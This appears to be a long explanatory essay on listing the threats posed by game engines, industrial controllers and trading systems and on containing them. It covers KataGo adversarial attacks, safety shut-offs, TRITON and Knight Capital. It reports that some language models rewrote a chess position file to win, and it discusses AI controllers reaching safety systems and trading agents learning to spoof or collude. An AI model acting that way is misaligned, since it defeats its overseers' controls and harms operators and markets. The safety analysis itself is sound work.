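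The first attack exploited the scoring rules that computer programs commonly use, which count every stone still on the board at the end as alive. The attacker secured one corner and left hopeless stones scattered around the rest of the board. KataGo passed, as a human might when the result looks obvious. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and its hopeless stones kept KataGo from scoring the territory around them. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

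The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired version. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits a move, a setting well beyond human strength, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. More searching helped only a little. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits a move, which can take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer. Human amateurs, however, beat the attacker easily.

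People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

In the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested why the network misjudges groups that form a loop. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count the empty points around it, and it may do this by passing counts from stone to stone. That method would work in more than 99.9% of cases but fail when a chain of stones connects back to itself. He was over 70% confident that something like this was happening.

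### Three repairs that did not hold

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the weakness could be fixed. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the attacker has few legal moves to choose from and a human can explain the danger to a beginner.

KataGo's developer had already begun using ring positions to start a small share of its practice games. The retrained network reliably beat the original attacker, but new attackers beat the retrained network. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Its win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as much, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI. Another won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. A third used an attack unrelated to rings, inducing KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, as if it could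 recapture, when the rule against repeating a position made the recapture illegal.

Next, the researchers ran nine rounds in which the attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but still lost 42% of its games to the last one at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games against this defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training made attacks harder without stopping them.

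The third repair changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches and so might miss a large ring. The researchers trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which doesn't have that restriction. The program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack, even at 65,536 visits. This is evidence against the idea that convolution alone causes the weakness, and the researchers now suspect the practice of training an engine by having it play itself.

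A list containing only the outcome "the engine loses" would have covered all of these defeats before anyone had thought of them, but a list of the *ways* KataGo could lose would have been badly incomplete. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses. An incident log for those years would have been empty, so statistical methods for estimating unseen types of incident would have had no data. Identifying the ring attack didn't allow people to prevent it. KataGo's developer pointed out in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that the attackers that beat the nine-round defender and the transformer were still capturing rings.

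These win rates are out of date, since the newest network tested dates from May 2024. More recent work treats the weakness as established and looks for others. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method that searches for game situations in which an agent blunders, without training an attacker for each one. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests agents against an opponent that can remove some of their options. It finds that self-taught agents perform poorly even in a toy version of poker with six states, which suggests that a small game does not guarantee a robust player. A Go opponent cannot remove options in this way, so the threat arises in Go only if something outside the game controls which moves are available.

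### Adding a screen, a command line and an arm

A legal move can affect more than the board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a student competition at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program evolved to play extremely distant moves. Its opponents tried to store a board big enough to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, so the program won by forfeit. The organisers had not listed the opponent's memory among the things a move could affect. A board of fixed size, as in Go, removes this threat.

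When a chess engine runs in a phone app, the app shows its moves on a screen, so the engine can affect a person. That person might stay up too late playing or use the app to cheat in a tournament. Cheating is a real harm, but no limit inside the engine can prevent it, because the engine receives the same position either way. The engine has little ability to persuade anyone through its moves. With 30 legal moves to choose from each turn, 40 moves could carry at most about 196 bits, or some 25 characters of text, and a fixed engine cannot learn to encode messages in them. The app's advertisements, payments and data collection can do more damage, but they are part of the app and need a separate list of threats. If the developers let the engine choose moves according to how long people keep playing, the threats from the engine and the app have to be listed together.

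A language model that plays chess through a command line can do more than choose moves. Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI agents, asked language models to beat a much stronger chess engine (Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2025). The models could type commands on the computer that ran the match and stored the position in a file. Some of them tampered with the match, for example by rewriting the file to give themselves a winning position. *Time* magazine reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview tried such tampering in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek's R1 tried it in 11%. Other models did so only after the researchers hinted that ordinary play would fail.

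It is debatable whether that was cheating, since the instruction was to win. Both models are now old, so the percentages are little evidence about current ones. The motive hardly matters for the threat list. The match record would show a win, one of the three permitted outcomes, even though the model had damaged a file that the list didn't mention. Yudkowsky had given the physical equivalent, rearranging the pieces while nobody is looking, as a way to win real-world chess. A model that can rewrite one file can usually do many other things with the same access, as coding agents do every day.

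The third addition is a robotic arm. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot at a tournament in Moscow gripped and broke its seven-year-old opponent's finger. According to *The Guardian*, which cited Russian news reports, the robot had just taken one of the boy's pieces, and he moved before it had finished. Chess federation officials said that he should have waited and that the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws. The robot had appeared at many earlier events.

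The harm came from a gripper closing on whatever was there, which required neither intelligence nor a wish to win. The chess was fine, so a weaker engine would have made no difference. The harm was also quite easy to foresee, because anyone checking what the arm could touch would have found the opponent's hand. A grip too weak to break a finger would have prevented that class of injury whatever move the engine chose. Robots that share a home with people have many more things within reach.

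### A program that only proves theorems

A theorem prover also works in an enormous space of possibilities, and it can be easier to contain than the chess robot. It searches for a proof of a mathematical statement and writes it in a formal language. A separate checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The checker can be short enough for people to inspect. The checker in HOL Light, a long-established system, has a core of roughly 400 lines.

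The proof checker then prevents people from accepting a false theorem, even if the prover is much cleverer than they are or is trying to mislead them. This guarantee is stronger than any available for Go, where nobody can quickly check that KataGo's move doesn't lose. It depends on the axioms being consistent, the checker having no bug that could make it accept a strange but invalid proof, and the formal statement meaning what people think it means. For example, a prover could correctly show that a piece of software never exceeds its memory limit after someone had typed in the wrong limit.

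Even a true theorem might do harm. A fast method for factoring large numbers, with a valid proof that it works, could help someone break widely used codes. Owners who worry about this can have the proof checker report only "proved" or "not proved" and keep the proof hidden. This removes most of the proof's value to mathematicians but limits the output to one bit per question.

### Which classes are closed

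| Deployment | Closed | Open | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine and referee program | Illegal moves, endless games, effects outside the match | The engine loses, unless the game is solved | Nothing except a checked move gets out, and the rules match those in the program |
| Engine in a phone app | Illegal moves | Cheating, overuse, the engine loses | The engine is fixed and has no access to the rest of the phone |
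| Language model with a command line | None by the rules of the game | Anything the commands can reach | (no limit to maintain) |
| Chess robot | Illegal moves, and broken fingers if the grip is too weak to cause them | Other injuries, the engine loses | Nobody fits a stronger motor |
| Theorem prover and checker | Acceptance of a false theorem | Misstated theorems, harmful uses of true ones | The checker and the axioms are sound |

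The bare engine passes the test for completeness even though nobody can predict its moves and clever opponents can make it lose. The rules of chess are only part of the reason, since the Palisade models and the Moscow robot were also playing chess. Limiting the program's output to a single checked move rules out the other classes of threat. That limit depends on how the engine is installed, and a developer could remove it in an afternoon without changing the engine.

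## Industrial controllers

An industrial controller runs a process in a factory or power station from moment to moment by reading instruments and operating valves, pumps and heaters. Pipes, switches and separate safety equipment restrain the process, much as a referee program stops a chess engine from playing an illegal move, but an industrial process can burn or poison people.

### A tank and its shut-off

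Most controllers work in a loop. A sensor measures something, such as the amount of liquid in a tank. The controller compares the reading with a target and sends a command to an actuator, such as a motorised valve, which changes the physical process. The sensor then takes a new reading. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that a controller chooses its commands from a model of the process, which it updates from feedback. If the sensor sticks while the tank is half full, a controller that is working correctly will keep filling it.

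Plants that handle dangerous materials often have a second system with its own sensor, logic and valve. It shuts the process down if a measurement passes a set limit and otherwise does nothing.

Suppose a tank holds 10 m³ of solvent. A switch separate from the controller trips at 9 m³ and closes a shut-off valve on the inlet pipe. The pipe can carry at most 0.5 m³ a minute, and the valve takes 10 seconds to close. At worst, solvent flows in at the full rate while the valve closes, which adds 0.5 × 10/60 ≈ 0.08 m³, so the tank stops filling at about 9.08 m³. This calculation doesn't depend on the controller's commands, so the tank wouldn't overflow whether the controller was a simple rule, a neural network or a program that an attacker had taken over.

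The margin is also large. The valve could take two minutes to close, or the pipe could carry twelve times as much, before the last cubic metre filled up. But the calculation assumes that the pipe is the only way in, that the switch and valve work, and that the controller cannot interfere with either. A fitter who adds a bypass around the shut-off valve removes the limit without touching the controller.

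The shut-off rules out only one class of outcome. The controller can still run the tank dry, which may wreck a pump, or fill it to 9 m³ so often that the plant keeps stopping. Every vessel the solvent reaches downstream also needs its own calculation.

### How far to trust the shut-off

In 2005, an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people after a tower was overfilled. According to Leveson, level sensors and alarms were out of order because maintenance had been deferred, safety devices were badly designed, and the emergency relief system made no allowance for a large release of liquid.

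IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, is based on the assumption that a shut-off will sometimes fail. It grades each safety function by how often it may fail when needed. The lowest grade allows between 1 failure in 10 and 1 in 100, and the next between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The standard also calls for enough separation that a fault in the ordinary controls doesn't disable the safety system.

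The frequency of testing has a large effect on these figures. Suppose the shut-off breaks unnoticed at a rate of λ = 0.02 times a year, and staff test and repair it every T years. On average, a breakdown happens halfway between two tests, so the shut-off is broken for about λT/2 of the time. That is 1% of the time with yearly tests and 5% with a test every five years.

So "the tank overflows" is closed only up to a stated probability, which depends somewhat on the controller's behaviour. If an ordinary controller overfills the tank once in ten years and the shut-off fails 1% of the time, the tank will overflow about once in a thousand years. A learned controller that saves money by running closer to the limit might overfill it every year, which would make an overflow ten times as likely. These estimates also assume that the two failures are unrelated. They would not hold against an attacker,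 or a capable AI system with the wrong goal, that could wait until the shut-off was out of order before overfilling the tank.

### Three methods of writing the list

People think of an overflow easily enough. To find less obvious hazards, engineers use formal methods.

Failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA) starts with the components. The analyst asks how each one could fail and follows the effects up through the system. For the tank, an entry might read "level sensor sticks at 5 m³; controller keeps the inlet open; shut-off has to act". The analyst then scores each failure. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses a version that rates severity, likelihood and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplies the three scores to give a priority between 1 and 125.

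A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that dates from the chemical industry of the early 1960s, starts with the process. A team divides the plant into sections and applies guide words such as "more", "less", "early" and "late" to what should happen in each. The team then asks, for example, what could cause "more flow" into the tank, what would follow and what would prevent harm. "Reverse flow" might remind somebody that solvent could run back up the inlet pipe if the supply pump stopped.

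In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, the analyst draws a diagram of everything that controls anything else, then checks each command for four ways it can be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it when it's needed, gives it when it creates a hazard, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or continues it too long or stops it too soon. For example, "open the inlet valve" is unsafe when the tank is nearly full, and also when it lasts too long.

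According to *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), the STPA handbook claims that these four headings are always complete. This is believable for any command in the diagram, because the headings cover almost every way of getting a command wrong. But they apply only to what the analyst has drawn, so they don't help find a bypass pipe or network cable left out of the diagram. The method would have missed the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals, as any other method would have.

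HAZOP has a different weakness. Heikkilä and colleagues explain that it looks for departures from the intended design and so assumes that the design itself is safe. Leveson thinks this is a poor assumption for software, which seldom breaks and more often does what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous. She cites the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant, where deliberate features of the control software made the reaction harder for the operators to control. The problem is worse with a neural network, because there may be no written account of what it should do in each situation.

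Leveson has an obvious interest in the success of her own method, so it is worth seeing how the methods compare in practice.

### What each method misses

Sulaman and colleagues had one person analyse a car's collision-avoidance system with FMEA and another analyse it with STPA. The FMEA list had 21 hazards and the STPA list had 22. Matching the lists left 30 distinct hazards, with two broad STPA entries each covering two FMEA entries. By the paper's entry-by-entry comparison, 11 hazards appeared on both lists, 8 only on the FMEA list and 11 only on the STPA list (the paper's summary diagram shows 9 for STPA). Each analyst therefore missed more than a quarter of the known hazards.

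The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate an animal population from two surveys. STPA found 11 of the 19 distinct hazards on the FMEA list, or 58%. If it found 58% of all hazards, then its 22 hazards imply a total of 22 × 19/11 = 38, which leaves eight on neither list. This is a crude estimate from a small study that Sulaman and colleagues did not intend as a quantitative comparison. It will be too low if hazards that are hard to find with one method are also hard to find with the other. For example, neither analyst found any hazard caused by human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

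The one security hazard in the study, an attacker posing as a measuring device, appeared only on the FMEA list. The analyst rated it highest for severity but lowest for likelihood, so its priority was 15 out of 125. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 80. Likelihood ratings make sense for parts that wear out, but an attacker may pick a weakness because nobody expects an attack there.

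HAZOP also leaves large gaps. MacGregor, in *Results Matter*, cites a review of 21 serious accidents in the United States between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people. The most common contributing factor was that the earlier hazard review had failed to identify a credible cause. MacGregor then took completed HAZOP reviews of oil and gas sites and analysed the same drawings with a second method, in which the analyst follows the material through the plant and imagines each component failing in turn. At a heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP team had listed 58 causes of trouble, and MacGregor found 93 with the second method. At a natural gas well, the figures were 67 and 119.

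At the oil facility, the HAZOP team found 23 causes in the first section of the plant, where the rival method found 24, but only 2 in the last section, where the rival method found 10. MacGregor suspects that the team was tired or running out of time. The gas well review showed no such decline. The rival method also missed hazards known only to people who worked at the sites, and nobody using it from drawings alone thought of hail or forest fires. MacGregor runs an engineering firm and was arguing for the rival method, and the extra causes it found may not have been dangerous. Still, a professional team with an experienced leader clearly missed many causes.

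Heikkilä and colleagues had a HAZOP team and an STPA team analyze the same autonomous container carriers. The teams came up with mostly similar scenarios, but the researchers published no counts. Teikari's review of hazard analysis methods for nuclear plant control systems reports that STPA has found some faults that older methods missed.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that developers can't be highly certain they have found every significant risk unless they use a systematic method. That seems right, but judging by the counts, using only one such method doesn't seem to be enough.

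### Why missing causes may not matter

These studies mostly count causes, which far outnumber the outcome classes that a threat list has to cover. MacGregor says reviewers typically expect dangerous material to escape if a vessel's pressure or temperature leaves its design range, an open tank floods, or somebody opens the wrong valve. A relief valve that keeps the pressure within range protects against most causes of high pressure, including unlisted ones.

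Engineers choose the size of the relief valve from the causes they know about. MacGregor gives the example of a control valve that sticks open while its bypass is also open, which can create a hazard that the stuck valve alone would not. If nobody thought of that combination, the relief valve may be too small. Likewise, if a second inlet raised the flow into the tank above 6 m³ a minute, the shut-off would close too late even though every part of it worked.

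Enforced limits therefore reduce, but don't remove, the need for a complete list of causes. Taylor's more modest aim in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* is that an analyst should know which types of hazard the analysis has found and which remain uninvestigated.

### Cooling a data centre and shaping a plasma

In 2018 Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picks the combination predicted to use the least energy without breaking its safety rules, and sends it back to the data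 centre.

The AI system that controls the data centre's cooling from the cloud has eight safety mechanisms, some more useful than others for ruling out a class of outcomes. One discards any action in which the AI has low confidence, but this does not protect against actions about which the AI is confident and wrong. The data centre's own control system then checks every instruction against separate limits, which are enforced as long as the cloud system cannot change the settings used in the check. Operators can also take over at any time, which returns the cooling to conventional rules.

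The system sometimes surprised its operators. One was amazed that it had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual. A minimum water temperature in the local limits would have applied to this strategy too.

According to Gamble and Gao, energy efficiency was 12% better than before when the autonomous system launched and about 30% better nine months later. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives savings of around 40% for an earlier version that only made recommendations. The two figures may not be comparable, but Gamble and Gao say they kept the autonomous system within a narrower range for safety, even though this saved less energy. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which would require another review of the threat list.

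Human oversight is at least possible when a system acts every five minutes, but not when it controls a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the extremely hot gas, or plasma, needed for nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network in a simulator to control the 19 magnetic coils of a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network then ran on the real machine without further training and adjusted the coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and also kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

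Training penalised the network for dangerous behaviour, such as letting the coil currents grow too large. This makes bad commands less likely but does not prevent them. Physical limits outside the network are firmer. The power supplies can deliver only limited voltage, and the vessel holds well under a gram of gas, too little to fuel a runaway reaction. If the network loses control, the plasma cools within a fraction of a second, though it may damage the machine first.

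Some chemical plants also use learned controllers. In 2022, one built by the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column for 35 days, and the plant's owner adopted it permanently the following year. In 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its AI controllers were working together at a Saudi Aramco gas plant. These are the supplier's own accounts, so they are weak evidence about safety. But a distillation column with an AI controller can keep the relief valves and shut-offs it had before, so the test can be applied to it much as it is to the tank.

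### How a closed class can reopen

In 2017 attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, now known as TRITON, that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. The attack went wrong and the controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware. If the attack had worked, the attackers might have disabled the shutdown system and then caused an accident it was meant to prevent.

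The TRITON attack showed that attackers can reach a plant's safety shut-off through its network. The safety controllers were separate devices with their own logic, but engineers programmed them from a computer that the attackers could also reach. A physical key switch could have blocked the changes, but it had reportedly been in the wrong position. An AI controller on such a network could use the same route if it were capable enough. A float that closes the tank's inlet mechanically can stick, but it has no software to reprogram.

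Remote connections create more of these routes, but they are often added for good reasons, such as letting a manufacturer diagnose a fault without sending someone to the site. Google's cooling system depends on a remote connection because its commands come from the cloud.

If a language model writes bad code for the ordinary controller, the tank still can't overflow, because that code doesn't affect the shut-off. But if the same model also writes the shut-off's logic, it could misunderstand the specification and make the same mistake in both, so the shut-off would no longer be an independent safeguard.

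Automatic checks can remove some of the mistakes. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih et al., 2024) ran generated programs through a compiler and a model checker, which searches a program's reachable states for any that break a stated rule. It then returned the errors to the language model for correction. This helped raise the success rate from 47% to 72%, with models that are now well out of date. A model checker can prove that a program always closes the valve when the reading passes 9 m³, but it can't detect that the sensor is in the wrong tank.

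### The guidance of December 2025

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber agency and seven partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The guidance describes predictive machine-learning models as typical of the layers close to the machinery, where they are used to detect faults or predict when parts will need maintenance. Some modern controllers run small models themselves. Language models are more common in the business offices, where they often process data exported from the plant.

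The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They advise owners to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional controls, and make sure operators keep the skills to run the plant by hand. They warn that adding AI "inevitably generates new failure states" and tell owners to add these to their existing safety procedures. They say their table of AI risks is not exhaustive.

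The agencies' advice is sensible for people who don't have a complete list of threats, because most of it concerns limits and fallbacks that work against more than one threat. But following it is voluntary, and a human in the loop is only a partial safeguard. The agencies warn that an active AI controller can let a problem escalate before operators notice it.

The agencies also prefer systems that send data out of the plant without giving the AI lasting access back in. A strictly one-way link stops an outside AI system from sending direct commands, but it only suits AI that gives advice. An AI controller has to send commands back, so Google's arrangement could not use such a link. An advisory AI can still do harm in the same way as the greenhouse screen, because an operator who believes an invented reading may open the wrong valve.

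### Which plants pass

Industrial control allows a complete list of threats for outcomes determined by a physical quantity, such as volume, pressure or temperature, when equipment beyond the controller's reach limits that quantity. The surrounding plant matters more than the controller's capability, at least until the controller can find a way to reach the safety system.

| Deployment | Closed | Open | What must stay true |
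|---|---|---|---|
| Tank controller with a separate shut-off | Overflow, up to the chance that the shut-off fails | The tank runs dry, repeated shutdowns, harm downstream | Nobody enlarges or bypasses the inlet, staff test the shut-off, and the controller cannot reach it |
| AI cooling with local checks | Settings outside the local limits | Wasted energy, poor choices within the limits | The cloud system cannot change the limits, and operators review the list before widening them |
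| Plasma controller in a research tokamak | A runaway reaction | Lost experiments, damage to the machine | The vessel holds only a tiny amount of fuel |
| AI adviser behind a one-way link | Direct commands to equipment | Whatever operators do on bad advice | Nobody adds a return connection |
| Language model that writes both control and safety programs | Only what pipes, vessels and mechanical devices prevent | Anything else the equipment can do | Those physical limits suit the plant as it is now |

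## Trading systems

A trading system decides when to buy and sell shares or other assets and sends its orders to an exchange. The firm that owns it can block orders that exceed set limits before they reach the exchange, but it can't control how other traders, whether people or programs, react to the orders it sends.

### From a signal to a trade

Suppose a model predicts that a share price will rise in the next minute. The trading program turns the prediction into an order, such as "buy 10,000 shares at no more than $50 each". A router may split this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for several exchanges. Each child order should then pass through a gateway, a separate program that rejects orders that are too large, too far from the current price or more than the firm can afford. The exchange runs its own checks and looks for a seller. If it finds one, it reports the trade to both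 sides, and the trading program updates its record of what the firm owns.

The trading program can send three main kinds of message, which place, change or cancel an order. Each message has only a few fields, such as the share, the quantity and the price, so the gateway can check it almost as easily as a referee program checks a chess move.

Unlike a chess move, which affects only the board, an order affects what other traders do. A large purchase pushes the price up. Programs that follow trends may then buy too, and a fund that had bet on a fall may have to buy shares to limit its losses. Even cancelling an order can affect other traders if it was one of the last offers to buy in a falling market. A trading program has few actions to choose from, but their possible effects include the reactions of thousands of other traders.

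### How much the firm can lose

Suppose the gateway rejects any order above $50,000, the program can send 100 orders a second, and an emergency stop takes 2 seconds to work. If a fault makes the program buy as fast as it can, it could send orders worth 100 × 2 × $50,000 = $10 million before the stop takes effect.

Suppose the gateway also has a gross limit of $5 million. This limit applies to the total of what the firm has bought and what it has sold short (borrowed and then sold), without subtracting one from the other. The program reaches the limit after one second, before the stop has worked. If the price then moves 10% against the firm, it loses $500,000.

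The gateway enforces the $5 million limit, but the 10% fall is an assumption. The gateway can't prevent a 30% fall, which would cost $1.5 million. If the firm has only bought shares, it can lose no more than the $5 million it paid, but short selling has no maximum loss. If the firm has sold $5 million of borrowed shares and the price triples, buying them back costs $15 million, a loss of $10 million.

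The limit also has to count orders that are still waiting to be filled. If it counts only completed trades, and the reports of those trades arrive half a second late, the program can send another $2.5 million of orders in the meantime.

A position limit doesn't cap losses that build up through repeated trading either. Suppose the faulty program alternates between $50,000 purchases and sales, losing 0.1% on each pair. At 50 pairs a second, it loses $2,500 a second, or $9 million an hour, while its position stays far below the $5 million limit. The firm needs a separate limit on losses.

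Together, these limits can replace the assumption about prices. If the gateway blocks short selling and stops all trading once the day's losses reach $200,000, the worst case is that the firm loses the $200,000 and its remaining $5 million of shares then become worthless. The resulting bound of about $5.2 million a day is very pessimistic, but it holds whatever the program does and however far the price falls.

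### The rules on limits

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers to have limits of this kind. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to firms that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers direct access. Their controls must be designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

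The rule lets the broker set the thresholds and requires controls to be "reasonably designed", which is a weaker standard than proof that they work. A broker could comply and still set a limit too high to be much use.

The European equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6. It requires a firm engaged in algorithmic trading to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. It also calls for checks before an order goes out, real-time alerts during trading, and further controls afterwards.

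Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. After somebody presses the stop in the example, the firm may still own $5 million of shares, and the price can keep falling while staff decide how to sell them. Selling them all at once may push the price down further.

A companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires exchanges to have arrangements for managing volatility and suspending a member's access. An exchange can therefore cut off a firm whose own shutdown mechanism has failed, though the firm may already have traded heavily by then.

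### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, an order router malfunctioned at Knight Capital, a US broker that then handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The router was ordinary software with no AI. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight had written new code for the router to handle a new type of customer order. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight's staff moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and nobody tested the function again.

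A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, orders with the reused flag activated Power Peg on that server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders long after the customers had received their shares. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

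Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

Knight lacked two checks at the point where orders left for the market. The first was a comparison between the orders leaving the router and those entering it, which would have shown that the customers' orders were already complete. The second was a control against erroneous orders. Knight had such controls, but they came before the router and so couldn't catch an error the router made.

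The second missing check was a capital limit that could stop orders automatically. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a gross limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block trading. Its monitoring tool only displayed positions, often late, and didn't show the limits. On average, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router almost immediately.

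Knight's compliance staff also did their safety review in the wrong order. They listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Until July 2012, the firm's written description of its systems left out an entire trading desk. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that cause, but the SEC criticised it for not considering more broadly how to stop erroneous orders from any system. A limit on the outcome would have covered both incidents.

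Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule had been in force for over a year before the accident.

Knight's orders also moved the prices of the stocks it was trading. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. Some other investors paid more or less than they otherwise would have. An estimate of the firm's losses that leaves out the effect of its orders on prices will therefore be too low when the orders are large.

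### The crash of 6 May 2010

A trading system can also harm the market while doing what its owner wants. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered most of the loss and ended the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) presents their findings.

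Investors were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe. One large investor wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the investor's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

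Selling 75,000 contracts at that pace requires total trading of about 833,000 contracts, or roughly 42,000 a minute. A human trader might have taken hours to sell the 75,000. That afternoon, fast trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, which normally suggests plenty of buyers, without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. The algorithm sold faster as the volume rose.

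Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms then switched off their systems or withdrew their offers, and some shares briefly traded at absurd prices. The futures price began to recover after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

The investor's own risk limits would have been little help, because limits designed to prevent losses would not normally block a sale of futures meant to reduce its exposure. A cap on the algorithm's pace or a minimum price would have helped more, but somebody would first have had to recognise that selling at 9% of trading volume could be dangerous.

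The algorithm's share of the blame is less clear than the headlines suggested. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, saw "no one culprit" in his statement *Crash Cart* and stressed the nervous market and the links between trading venues. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. US authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash.

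Spoofing uses only the ordinary messages for placing and cancelling orders. The spoofer creates a false impression of demand and profits when other traders respond by moving the price. A gateway that checks one message at a time cannot detect this, because honest traders also cancel orders constantly. A system trained to make money might learn to spoof without anyone intending it to. Exchanges can look for suspicious patterns across many orders, but they usually catch the manipulation only after it has begun.

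### Learning to trade less

Trading systems might also learn to avoid competing with one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests this in a simulated market where each trader knows an asset's true value and tries to profit before the price reflects that value.

An example calculated from the model's formulas shows why traders are tempted to collude. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and every 1,000 shares that the informed traders buy raises the price by $1. If two traders compete, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8, leaving a profit of $4 a share, or $16,000 each. If they collude and buy only 3,000 each, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. But either could gain by cheating. If one bought 4,500 shares while the other bought 3,000, the first would make $20,250 and the second $13,500.

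Other investors lose when the traders hold back. The price then reflects only half of the news about the asset's value, instead of two-thirds.

Dou and colleagues gave the trading decisions to two programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Each program kept a table with a score for every order it might place in every situation it could recognise. It could choose from 15 order sizes, and it saw the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price. After each trade, the program adjusted the score for the order it had just chosen:

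new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score available next)

α = 0.01 sets how much weight the latest result gets, and ρ = 0.95 sets how much future profits count. The programs mostly chose at random at first, then increasingly chose the order with the highest score. They couldn't communicate, and neither had a model of the other.

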